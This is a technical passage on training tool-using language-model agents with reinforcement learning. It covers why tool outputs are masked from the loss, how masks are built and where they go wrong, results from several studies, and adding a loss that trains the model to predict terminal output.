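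Training on one task can also make a model worse at others. The 7-billion-parameter model scored best on TravelPlanner when trained with the densest reward, but that training lowered its average on seven sets of search questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a dense, task-specific reward. Density can't be the whole explanation, because the success-only reward also lowered the average, to 38.7%.

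*ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper version of this problem with turn-level credit. The study trained Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters with GRPO and with five turn-level methods, including *TRACE*, and tested them on two tool-use benchmarks. The turn-level methods beat GRPO in 19 of 20 comparisons on tasks that needed only tools from training, but did worse than GRPO in 19 of 20 on tasks that needed unfamiliar tools. With *TRACE*, for example, the smaller model's success rate on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, rose from 58.3% to 69.1% with familiar tools but fell from 56.8% to 55.2% with unfamiliar ones.

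Fang and colleagues think turn-level credit discourages the trial and error a model needs with a new tool. On AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar tools, a model trained with MatchTIR, one of the five methods, made about 21 calls per task, compared with about 32 for a model trained with GRPO, but it made fewer than half as many useful trial calls. MatchTIR rewards calls that match a reference sequence, so it probably discourages exploration more than a method that measures progress would. The researchers were also promoting a rival method and ran all the baselines themselves, and one of the two benchmarks had only 32 tasks with unfamiliar tools.

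Tao and colleagues report good transfer from a fixed document collection to the open web. This need not conflict with the point above, because their agents used the same tools in both settings to search, open pages and find text within them. A developer whose agent will have to use new tools should compare the two kinds of credit on tools held out of training.

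## Why tool outputs are masked from the loss

The optimiser multiplies advantages by the gradients of token probabilities, regardless of how the advantages are computed, and many tokens in a rollout come from tools. Training software needs extra code to mask those tokens, but the mask follows directly from the mathematics of the policy gradient.

### Deriving the mask

Let $x$ be the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the rollout. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the policy wrote token $t$ and 0 if a tool returned it. The probability of the whole rollout is

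$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t:\,m_t=1}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\prod_{t:\,m_t=0}P_{\text{env}}(y_t\mid h_t)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, including things the model can't see, such as files on a remote machine. In the perfume rollout, the first product contains the probability that the model writes a query about Britney Spears's birthplace. The second contains the probability that the search engine answers that query with the passage about McComb. A fixed engine over a fixed copy of Wikipedia returns the same passages every time, so this probability is 1. A live web search is less predictable, but for a given query its probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters $\theta$ either.

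Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible rollouts of probability times reward. Because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

As in Lambert's derivation, taking the logarithm separates the two products, and the environment's part has a derivative of zero. This leaves

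$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

In this formula, $m_t$ is the loss mask. Replacing the reward with an advantage gives the update that PPO and GRPO start from. The model can get better passages only by writing better queries, and the query tokens already receive credit for that.

The argument requires that the tool's output depend on $\theta$ only through what the model wrote. This condition fails if the model being trained also acts as the tool. The tool doesn't have to be simple, predictable or visible to the model.

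Masked text still affects learning, because every token the model writes after a search depends on the passages in its context. Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages returned per search while training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO. The model's average exact-match score was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suggest that one passage often lacks the needed fact, while five include irrelevant text, which may lead the model to learn to ignore what it retrieves.

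### What an unmasked loss adds

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text it didn't write. Without the mask, the software therefore computes probabilities for the tool's tokens too, and the update gains an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,m_t=0}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This term trains the model to imitate search results when the advantage is positive, and makes the same kind of text less likely when it is negative. In the first perfume rollout, 600 of the 720 terms, or 83%, would be for search-result tokens. If the third rollout retrieved the same passage about the perfume before going wrong, the first rollout would push the model towards reproducing the passage and the third would push it away. Neither push changes what the search engine returns, but both alter parameters that the model also uses to reason and write queries.

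Verma describes including tool outputs in the loss as reinforcing "text the model never chose". *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, points out that an unmasked loss would reward the model for memorising rows of particular databases. Its tools return query results, column summaries and keyword matches, all of which contain raw data. The agent needs to learn how to inspect a database, and memorised rows don't help with a new one.

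The extra term also undermines the baseline. Subtracting a baseline is harmless for tokens that the model sampled, because their gradient terms average to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

For a tool's tokens, the average uses the tool's probabilities in place of the model's:

$$\sum_a P_{\text{env}}(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

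The average gradient of the log-probability of a tool's output is generally not zero unless the model already predicts that output perfectly. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is 0.9 when the token appears and −0.1 when another token appears. The average is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0 if the model does the sampling, but 0.9 if a tool returns that token every time.

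A constant error in the baseline therefore affects the model's own tokens and tool text differently. If PPO's value network overestimates every reward by 0.1, the updates from the model's own tokens get noisier but don't shift in a consistent direction. Tool text gets an average advantage of about −0.1, so training keeps making it less likely.

When training discourages a token that the model samples, the model samples it less often, so the push against it weakens. A search engine keeps returning the same words however low a probability the model gives them, so training can keep lowering their probability. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the average push on its logit is about a thousand times as strong if a tool always returns it as it is if the model samples it. Clipping limits the change from each batch, but the changes can still add up over hundreds of batches.

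Even a perfect baseline doesn't remove the extra term. A passage that names the right birthplace raises the chance of success, so its tokens have a positive advantage on average, while those of a useless passage have a negative one. An unmasked loss would therefore train the model to predict helpful passages, whatever query it had written. This might make the model more likely to make up such passages itself, though the experiments below didn't measure that.

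### The ratio, the KL penalty and the divisor

PPO and GRPO don't use the plain policy gradient. They weight each advantage by a clipped ratio of new to old probabilities. For a whole rollout, the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel:

$$\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t:\,m_t=1}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

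The correct ratio for a tool's token is always 1. Without a mask, the software computes how much more or less likely the model has become to produce the search engine's words. If the advantage is positive, training raises the probability of those words until the ratio reaches 1.2. This limit caps how much the model learns to imitate the passage, but it doesn't measure how far the model's behaviour has changed. The software in *ReToolSQL* computes both the ratio and the loss only for tokens whose mask is 1.

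The same cancellation applies to the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence between the two distributions of rollouts is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t m_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

The average of this log ratio can't be negative when the tokens come from $\pi_\theta$, but it can be when they come from a tool. If the software subtracts the log ratio from the reward without a mask, a model that predicts search results worse than the starting model did gets a bonus instead of a penalty. GRPO normally uses a different estimate that is never negative, but applying it to tool text would still penalise the model for changing its predictions of that text, which is not a change in how it acts.

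With the notation used here, the PPO objective of Jin and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t:\,m_t=1}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for token $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Their GRPO version averages this quantity over the five rollouts in a group and subtracts a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which also skips retrieved tokens.

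The mask applies to the divisor as well as the sum. In the first perfume rollout, the divisor is 120, so each of the model's tokens has a weight of 1/120. If the software masked the sum but divided by the full length of 720 tokens, each weight would be 1/720. If the fourth rollout, which failed, also had 120 tokens of the model's own text but no searches, its tokens would still have a weight of 1/120, so it would count six times as much as the successful first rollout. Dividing by the full length therefore makes training less sensitive to rollouts with a lot of retrieved text, which are often the ones that show whether searching works.

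Whether this problem occurs depends on how the software averages the loss. Ye and colleagues' formula sums the terms from all the rollouts in a group and divides by their combined length. Counting tool text in that length would shrink every update in the group by the same factor, so it wouldn't favour rollouts with little retrieved text.

### Training with and without the mask

Masking is common in software for training agents. *AlphaApollo* (2025) reports that two such systems, VerlTool and RL-Factory, give tool tokens zero weight to stabilise training. *AgentMath* (2025) also masks the output of a code interpreter during supervised training, with the stated aim of keeping the model from memorising outputs that the interpreter can compute. The derivation above doesn't apply to supervised training, which imitates a fixed text and has no environment probabilities to drop out.

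Far fewer papers test the mask directly than use it. Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models using PPO, with and without the mask, and reported these exact-match scores:

| Question set | 7 billion, masked | 7 billion, unmasked | 3 billion, masked | 3 billion, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.480 | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.346 |
| TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.484 |
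| PopQA | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.382 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.244 |
| Musique | 0.196 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Bamboogle | 0.432 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.262 |

On every dataset, the larger model scored higher with the mask, by 0.061 to 0.128. The smaller model gained about half as much on average, and it scored slightly higher without the mask on Musique and Bamboogle. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its gap of 0.016 amounts to two questions. Jin and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent, which is true of the averages and of the larger model.

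The 7-billion-parameter model trained without the mask still beat both ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and reinforcement learning without search. But the 3-billion-parameter model trained without the mask averaged 0.262, below the 0.270 of ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, so it lost its advantage over a method that needs no training.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the table gives only one score per setting. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, switching from PPO to GRPO with the mask on lowered the average score almost as much as removing the mask did. When a run diverged, Jin and colleagues went back to the most recent stable checkpoint. If that happened in an unmasked run, part of the gap between masked and unmasked runs may come from fewer useful training steps. They report that training was more stable with the mask, as expected from the runaway effect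 described above.

The comparison only turns the whole mask on or off, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from imitating or suppressing passages and how much from the divisor or the KL penalty. Each retrieval could add up to 500 tokens, the same as the limit on a response, so tool text could have a large influence in any of these ways. The test also covers only encyclopedia passages. Error messages and file listings may have different effects, and some work from 2026 deliberately trains models to predict them.

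### Copying evidence from a masked document

The derivation depends on a token's source, not its content, so the same sentence can be masked in one place and trained on in another. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on this distinction. Before answering, its model must write out the relevant evidence from the retrieved documents, keeping the original wording. The mask covers the documents but not the evidence the model writes out.

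In the perfume rollout, the sentence saying that Spears was born in McComb would be masked where it appears in the search engine's passage. If the model copied that sentence into its evidence, the copied tokens would count in the loss, because the policy gradient includes tokens the model sampled from its own probabilities. Training can then make the model better at choosing the right sentence from a long passage.

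Zhao and colleagues also reward the evidence. A frozen Llama model with 3 billion parameters receives the question and the evidence, but not the documents, and generates an answer. The policy's reward combines the F1 score of that answer, the F1 score of the policy's own answer and a format reward. They use a model from a different family than the policy to try to keep the reward from reflecting the policy's habits.

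The models were instruct versions of Qwen2.5 trained with GRPO. Across seven question sets, the 3-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 52.4 with the evidence step and 49.2 without it. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6 with the step and 57.2 without it. The version without evidence also lacked the rewards for evidence, and no run kept the evidence but masked its tokens from the loss. The gain could therefore come from writing the evidence down, from being rewarded for it or from training on its tokens.

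### Masking search results that the model invents

In *SSRL*, the model writes its own search results from memory. It samples every token, including the search results, so $m_t$ should be 1 throughout. Masking the results removes terms that belong in the policy gradient.

*MRC-MMAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that divide their work among several roles, derives the error this causes. Leaving aside the change in the divisor, masking tokens that the policy wrote changes the expected update by

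$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t\in\text{masked}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is zero only if the gradient terms of the masked tokens are uncorrelated with the advantage. In *SSRL* they are probably correlated, because a made-up passage that gives the right birthplace is more likely to lead to the right answer.

Fan and colleagues trained instruct versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, and found that masking tool outputs from the loss improved performance across their benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model also wrote more searches when trained with the mask. Their explanation is that the mask prevents the model from simply copying retrieved information and forces it to reason more. But the mask doesn't cover the answer, so copying a fact from a passage into the answer earns the same credit with or without the mask.

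Noise is a more likely explanation. With only five rollouts per question, a single advantage is a poor estimate of the quality of each sentence in a long passage. Masking the passages biases the update, but the reduction in noise may outweigh the bias. The mask may also keep training from suppressing facts the model already knows. If a rollout recalls the right birthplace but then gives a wrong answer, a negative advantage makes the true statement less likely unless it is masked. Fan and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

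Their own results under a different reward partly contradict the first finding. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on the benchmark questions themselves without reference answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the reward is based on agreement with the most common answer. These are the instruct models' average exact-match scores on six question sets:

| Model | With mask | Without mask |
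|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.5% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.3% | 48.4% |

Three of the four models did better without the mask, including the one with the largest gap, 9.1 points. This fits the noise explanation, since 32 rollouts give a much steadier estimate than five, so the bias from dropping real terms matters more. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a model training on the test questions benefits directly from strengthening the facts it recalls about them, and the mask removes that benefit. The cause remains unclear because these runs also used a different batch size from the earlier ones and no KL penalty, and the earlier comparison used only Llama models.

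Masking the invented passages doesn't keep them from changing, because the model writes them with the same parameters it uses for everything else. Fan and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the starting model write the passages, with the mask on. This satisfies the conditions of the derivation, since the frozen copy's output doesn't depend on $\theta$. But the average fell from 35.2% to 21.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 43.1% to 22.4% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The mask makes the gradient correct for the tool the model has, but it doesn't compensate for poor information from that tool.

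## How the mask is built, and how it goes wrong

A token's mask value depends only on whether the policy sampled it. The training software can record this with certainty when it adds the token to the rollout. Most faults arise when the software discards this information and later infers it from the finished text.

### One short rollout, token by token

A chat model reads a conversation through a chat template, a pattern that wraps each message in special tokens to mark who is speaking and where the turn ends. Hugging Face's guide *Agentic RL: Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026) prints the tokens of a small example for Qwen2.5, in which a user asks for 2 + 2 and the model calls a calculator. With ten invented tokens of reasoning added before the call, the mask looks like this:

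| Part of the rollout | Tokens | Source | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | varies | Developer and user | 0 |
| Reasoning | 10 | Model | 1 |
| Calculator call and end-of-turn token | 21 | Model | 1 |
| Template text before the result | 7 | Software | 0 |
| The result, "4" | 1 | Tool | 0 |
| Template text after the result | 10 | Software | 0 |
| Answer, "4.", and end-of-turn token | 3 | Model | 1 |

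The loss covers 34 tokens, and its divisor is also 34.

Only one of the 18 tokens between the call and the answer is the tool's result. The other 17 are template text that opens and closes the tool's reply and then opens the model's next turn, and they also need a mask value of 0. If a developer masked only the "4", successful rollouts would train the model to open a tool reply right after its own call, and so bring it closer to inventing the result.

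The model sampled both end-of-turn tokens, so they get a 1 in the mask. Masking them would remove the training signal for when to stop. If a length limit cuts a turn short and the software adds the closing token, that token gets a 0.

Inserted text can look like the model's own output. For example, after an invalid action, Search-R1 inserts a first-person sentence, as if the model had noticed its mistake. The model didn't sample this sentence, so its tokens need a mask value of 0. Software that finds observations by looking for the tags around retrieved passages would miss it. The model might then learn to announce mistakes, because the sentence would be reinforced in every rollout that recovered and succeeded.

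Some agents replace earlier turns with a summary when the context fills up. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last replacement as prompt, with a mask of 0, and training only on what follows. This can leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. Fireworks, which provides model training, keeps the earlier turns for training. Its software ends one training sequence at the replacement and starts another, in which the new prompt is masked context. All the sequences from a rollout have the same reward and advantage.

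Hugging Face's claim that the training objective is undefined once software has rewritten the history seems too strong. The policy gradient needs the probability of each sampled token given the context the model had at the time, and the rewriting can count as part of the environment. The split sequences preserve those contexts. If the model wrote the summary itself, the summary's tokens get a mask value of 1 in the sequence where the model sampled them and 0 in the next sequence, where the software pastes them in.

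### The same text as different tokens

A simple way to program an agent is to keep the conversation as a list of messages and tokenise the whole list again for training. This can change the tokens even when the text stays the same, because a tokeniser has one standard way of splitting a string but a model can sample other splits. In Hugging Face's example, the model writes "hello" as two tokens, "he" and "llo", and the tokeniser turns the same text into the single token "hello".

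Suppose a tool's reply follows. The sampled sequence is "he", "llo", end of turn, start of reply, and its mask is 1, 1, 1, 0. Re-tokenisation merges the first two tokens, so the sequence becomes "hello", end of turn, start of reply. If the software applies the old mask by position, the third 1 falls on the start of the tool's reply, and every later boundary is also off by one.

Rebuilding the mask from the new text can fix the boundaries, but the recorded probabilities are still wrong. Suppose the model gave "he" a probability of 0.01 and then "llo" 0.9, for a combined probability of 0.009. The trainer now computes a probability for "hello", say 0.6, although the model never sampled that token. If the software compares 0.6 with 0.009, the ratio is about 67 before any learning. PPO's clipping removes the gradient if the advantage is positive, but it doesn't apply if the advantage is negative,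 so the faulty token then counts about 67 times as much as it should.

*T1* notes that one displaced token also changes the context of everything after it. The paper identifies three causes in the software that runs an agent. The first is the non-standard split just described. The second is that the software reads a tool call into a data structure and writes it back out with different spacing. The third is that some templates save space by deleting the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. If the software presents each tool result as a user message, every result erases reasoning the model sampled earlier. LMSYS (2026), which develops the training framework Miles, describes the same deletion.

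### Keeping the exact token numbers

The remedy is called "token-in, token-out". The software stores the numbers of the sampled tokens in a running list and never tokenises them again. It still decodes a copy into text to see whether the model called a tool, but that text doesn't go back into the prompt. When a tool replies, the software tokenises only the reply and its template text and adds them to the list. *T1* records a mask value and a log-probability for each token $j$ along the way:

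$$m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy sampled token } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad q_j=m_j\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j\mid y_{<j})$$

The mask therefore grows with the rollout, and nobody has to reconstruct it. The "hello" example remains two tokens, each with the probability the model gave it.

Several training systems from 2026 work this way. *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes token IDs through every stage and tokenises only new messages. *Miles v0.1* (2026) lets the server that runs the model control tokenisation, and overrides any token fields that the agent's program supplies. The paper on the language model *GLM-5* (2026) calls token-in, token-out "critical" for asynchronous training, in which some machines generate rollouts while others update the model. This method keeps the tokens used in training the same as those the model sampled, and lets the generating machines send unfinished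 fragments without waiting for re-tokenisation.

Agents often reach a model through an interface that exchanges only text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that makes such an interface also return the token IDs for the prompt and the response. The training framework verl has a separate interface that takes and returns tokens.

Developers disagree about how to add a tool's reply. Hugging Face's method renders a dummy conversation with and without the reply and uses the difference as the reply's tokens. This works only if adding a reply leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call only when that call is the last message, so adding a reply removes the block. Changing one line of the template fixed the problem.

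Prime Intellect instead uses "renderers", hand-written programs for each model family that turn messages into tokens, record which message each token came from, and extend a conversation without rewriting what the model sampled. Hugging Face considers these mostly unnecessary for reinforcement learning, because most of their safeguards address problems that don't arise when the software never re-tokenises the model's text. Every new model also needs another renderer. Hugging Face accepts, however, that renderers are useful when a service returns only messages.

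Hugging Face's own example suggests that the method has a second requirement, although Hugging Face claims that leaving earlier tokens unchanged is the only one. The Qwen2.5 template puts a newline after each end-of-turn token, but the model stops at that token and never samples the newline. The dummy conversation without the reply includes the newline, so the subtraction removes it. Following the method literally therefore trains the model on conversations that are missing a newline before every tool reply.

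The mask and probabilities are still correct in that case, since the model saw that context. But the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or trailing space can seriously degrade a trained model when the deployed template differs from the one used in training. Laguna's developers therefore render the whole history with the production template after every generation step, inserting the model's raw tokens unchanged, and check that the result exactly matches the decoded rollout.

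### Carrying value across an observation

GRPO needs only the mask, because all the model's tokens in a rollout share one advantage. PPO estimates an advantage for each token from the value network's predictions, so the implementation also needs a rule for what counts as the next step after the last token of a query.

Let $k^+$ be the next token that the model sampled after token $k$, skipping any observation in between. A suitable form of PPO's usual estimator is

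$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k^+})-V(s_k),\qquad A_k=\delta_k+\gamma\lambda A_{k^+}$$

Here $V(s_k)$ is the predicted reward just before the model generates token $k$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how far the estimate extends past the next prediction. The value network receives the observation as context, but the observation tokens get no advantage or prediction target.

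Suppose again that, in the perfume rollout, the value network predicts 0.4 just before the last token of the query and 0.9 once the passage is in the context. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward yet, $\delta_k$ is 0.5, so the query gets credit for the passage it retrieved. If the software treated the observation as the end of the rollout, the next value would be 0 and $\delta_k$ would be −0.4, which would penalize the search.

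A less obvious error is to run the estimator through the observation as if the model had written it. The token after the query is then the first token of the passage, where the prediction is still about 0.4. The rise to 0.9 happens inside the passage, and the mask discards any advantage there. Some of the credit still reaches the query, but it is multiplied by $\lambda$ at every token. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a rise at the end of a 300-token passage, the query receives about two ten-millionths of the credit.

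This error disappears when $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, because the predictions inside the passage cancel and the advantage at the query token is the final reward minus the prediction there. Search-R1 uses this form of the advantage, so a long passage does not reduce the credit that reaches the query.

### Unstable training despite a correct mask

Masked text remains in the context, where it can make the model's own writing worse. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in base models trained, without a supervised warm-up, to solve mathematics problems by running code. Training was smooth when each rollout allowed only one response, but it collapsed, with repeated spikes in the size of the gradient, when rollouts allowed several turns.

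Xue and colleagues traced the collapse to tokens that had very low probabilities under the model. The interpreter's output in early turns contained many of them, a sign that it was unlike text the model would write. In their example, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn. Low-probability passages appeared in its text in the second and third turns, and its text in the fourth was nonsense.

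The mask covers the interpreter's output but can't cover the nonsense, because the model sampled it. Low-probability tokens produce large updates because the gradient on a sampled token's logit is one minus its probability, which is close to 0 for an expected token and close to 1 for a very unlikely one. A small absolute change in such a token's probability can also produce a large ratio between its new and old probabilities. If the probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.005, the ratio is 50, and PPO's clipping doesn't limit it when the advantage is negative. Negative advantages are common here because nonsense usually leads to a wrong answer, and they also apply to the sound reasoning in the first turn.

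SimpleTIR drops a rollout from the update if any turn contains neither a tool call nor an answer. A nonsensical turn often has neither, so this removes many of the harmful gradients and avoids penalizing good early turns for a later bad one. But the model also never receives a direct penalty for the bad turn. Dropping rollouts that hit a length limit is a separate choice.

*AgentMath* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, and 30.9% on the 2025 contest. ZeroTIR, another method applied to a Qwen2.5 base model of the same size, scored 46.7% and 30.0%. The gap is about one problem in 2024 and less than one in 2025, and the methods differ in more than the filter. The pattern of probabilities across turns is stronger evidence for the mechanism.

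### Masking the model's own tokens

A mask can also cover too much. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, tested several such masks, though in training that used no outcome reward. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates the rollouts and a teacher model scores each token. The advantage is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

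so a token becomes more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. Every run masked the tool outputs. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it trained only on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Kong and colleagues then tested it on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where an agent often has to wait for the customer to reply.

The untrained student completed 41.5% of the customer-service tasks. After 20 updates on all its own tokens, it completed 11.5%. It had fallen into a habit of asking the customer a question and calling a tool in the same turn, before any reply could arrive. Kong and colleagues hoped to prevent this by leaving some tokens out of the loss, with these results after 20 updates:

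| What the loss left out | Household tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing tags of tool calls | 76.3% | 4.9% |
| Whole tool calls | 79.7% | 3.0% |
| All negative advantages | 80.0% | 3.6% |
| The 5% of tokens that the teacher's own training had most discouraged | 76.6% | 29.9% |

The first three masks did worse on customer service than training on everything, and each run had its own faults. With the tags masked, 29% of completed calls on customer-service tasks were not valid JSON, compared with 0.3% when whole calls were masked. Without negative advantages, 88% of correctly formed calls named tools that didn't exist, so the teacher's corrections had apparently been keeping the student to the available tools.

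The household scores were all between 76% and 80%, so a developer who tested only on that training task would have seen nothing wrong.

The way the software found calls complicates the result for whole calls. It counted opening and closing tags, so an opening tag without a closing tag extended the mask into later text and excluded some of the reasoning after the malformed call from training.

The best mask also removed some of the model's own tokens, including 19% of the opening tags in a sample of its training rollouts. Which tags it removed depended on context, whereas the tag mask removed all of them. These results come from one small student, trained with a teacher that scores each token separately. Under an outcome reward, masking the calls would remove the only direct training signal for writing queries, so the harm could be different and perhaps greater.

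### Masks in supervised training

A supervised warm-up uses the same mask, with 1 for the demonstrated reasoning, calls and answers, and 0 for everything else. Another model may have written the demonstrations, so the mask here marks what the student should learn to write. Training makes every token marked 1 more likely, since there are no negative advantages. Verma warns that an agent trained on tool outputs with supervised learning learns to invent web pages and confirmation screens while its loss falls smoothly.

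*AgentMath* reports a small test of the mask on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with 20,000 demonstrations. Adding the mask raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 50.8% to 53.3% on the 2025 AIME. Each score averages 32 attempts, but each gain is less than one problem out of 30, and the table gives results from one training run per setting. The effect seems likely to be larger for web agents, because their demonstrations can consist mostly of page content.

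Verma also describes a fault that can leave the mask empty. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has an option to compute the loss only on the assistant's text, which it finds using markers in the chat template. The template for Qwen3.5 lacks these markers. Some versions of the library stop with an error, while others return a mask of all zeros and continue training, so the model learns nothing. The Qwen developers rejected proposals to add the markers because they consider masking the framework's job, so users have to edit the template themselves.

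Verma says the loss curve can still look plausible during such a run. But the average loss over no tokens would normally be zero or undefined, so a convincingly falling curve more likely means the software is training on every token, which is the opposite fault.

A correct mask can still be applied wrongly in the loss. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, uses one probability ratio for each rollout. Verma reports that TRL's default loss setting then combines one value per rollout with a mask that has one value per token, which multiplies each advantage by the rollout's token count. A rollout of 2,000 tokens would get ten times the weight of one with 200.

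### Checks that catch these faults

Most of these faults don't stop training, so developers have to look for them. The checks below come from Verma, Hugging Face, *Miles v0.1* and the Laguna report.

| Check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The mask and the token list have the same length | Re-tokenised text |
| The mask contains at least one 1 | An empty mask |
| Tool results are all 0 and tool calls are all 1 | Training on tool text, or never training on calls |
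| A person reads one decoded rollout with the mask laid over it | Shifted boundaries, inserted sentences |
| Adding a tool reply leaves earlier tokens unchanged | A template that rewrites history |
| The production template reproduces the rollout exactly | Missing newlines and similar differences |
| Before the first update, the probability ratio is close to 1 | Tokens or context that differ from what the model sampled |

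The last check is the broadest, but it needs a tolerance. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can give the same token different probabilities, even with identical parameters. For some tokens, one gave a probability of about 1 and the other about 0. Comparing turns can help separate the causes. A mismatch that is present before the first tool call probably comes from differences in the two programs' arithmetic, while one that starts right after a tool reply suggests that the tokens have changed.

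## Training the model to predict tool outputs

The derivation that justifies masking tool outputs applies only to the expected-reward objective, so a second objective could still use them. A tool's output shows what the model's action caused, even if the attempt later fails. Suppose all 16 attempts at a terminal task fail, and in one of them the model runs a script and gets an error because the module "pandas" is missing. The model would learn nothing from this group under GRPO, but training it to predict the error message would still teach it what running such a script leads to.

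Shrivastava and colleagues argue that masking discards the most abundant signal in a terminal agent's rollouts. Even a failed attempt contains file listings, build errors and the contents of configuration files. A model has to track things the terminal shows only in part, such as which files an earlier command created, to predict this text well. A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions.

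### A prediction loss beside the policy gradient

Their method, ECHO, keeps GRPO for the model's own tokens and adds the ordinary next-token loss for the terminal's output:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $O$ is the set of observation tokens in a rollout, $|O|$ is their number, and $O'$ is the subset that the model learns to predict. The added term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the terminal's output. A token with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3 and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.1, before multiplication by the weight $\lambda$.

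ECHO adds little computation. Training on the model's own tokens already requires running the whole rollout, including observations, through the network, which produces a probability at every position. ECHO also uses probabilities at observation positions, so it needs no additional rollouts, second network or second pass.

The subset $O'$ leaves out the warnings that the agent software inserts after a malformed call. These warnings are so repetitive that the model memorised them within about 60 steps, as the loss on them fell from 5.6 per token to under 0.05. The loss on real terminal output levelled off between 0.05 and 0.10, because file names, byte counts and error formats keep varying.

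Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.2. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. Smaller ones had little reliable effect, and at 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, the policy in some runs collapsed into producing rollouts whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

A likely explanation for the predictable outputs is that a strong prediction loss damages the parameters the model also uses to write commands. Bad commands then produce repetitive errors, which are easy to predict. The model is less likely to have learned to choose boring commands to make their outputs easier to predict, because the loss contains no direct incentive to do that. Its gradient treats the commands as fixed and optimizes only the predictions that follow them.

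### Results on terminal tasks

The table gives pass rates after training on the tasks described earlier. In the second row, training started from the version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from expert demonstrations. TBLite is a set of 100 terminal tasks designed for small models, and TerminalBench-2.0 is a harder public benchmark.

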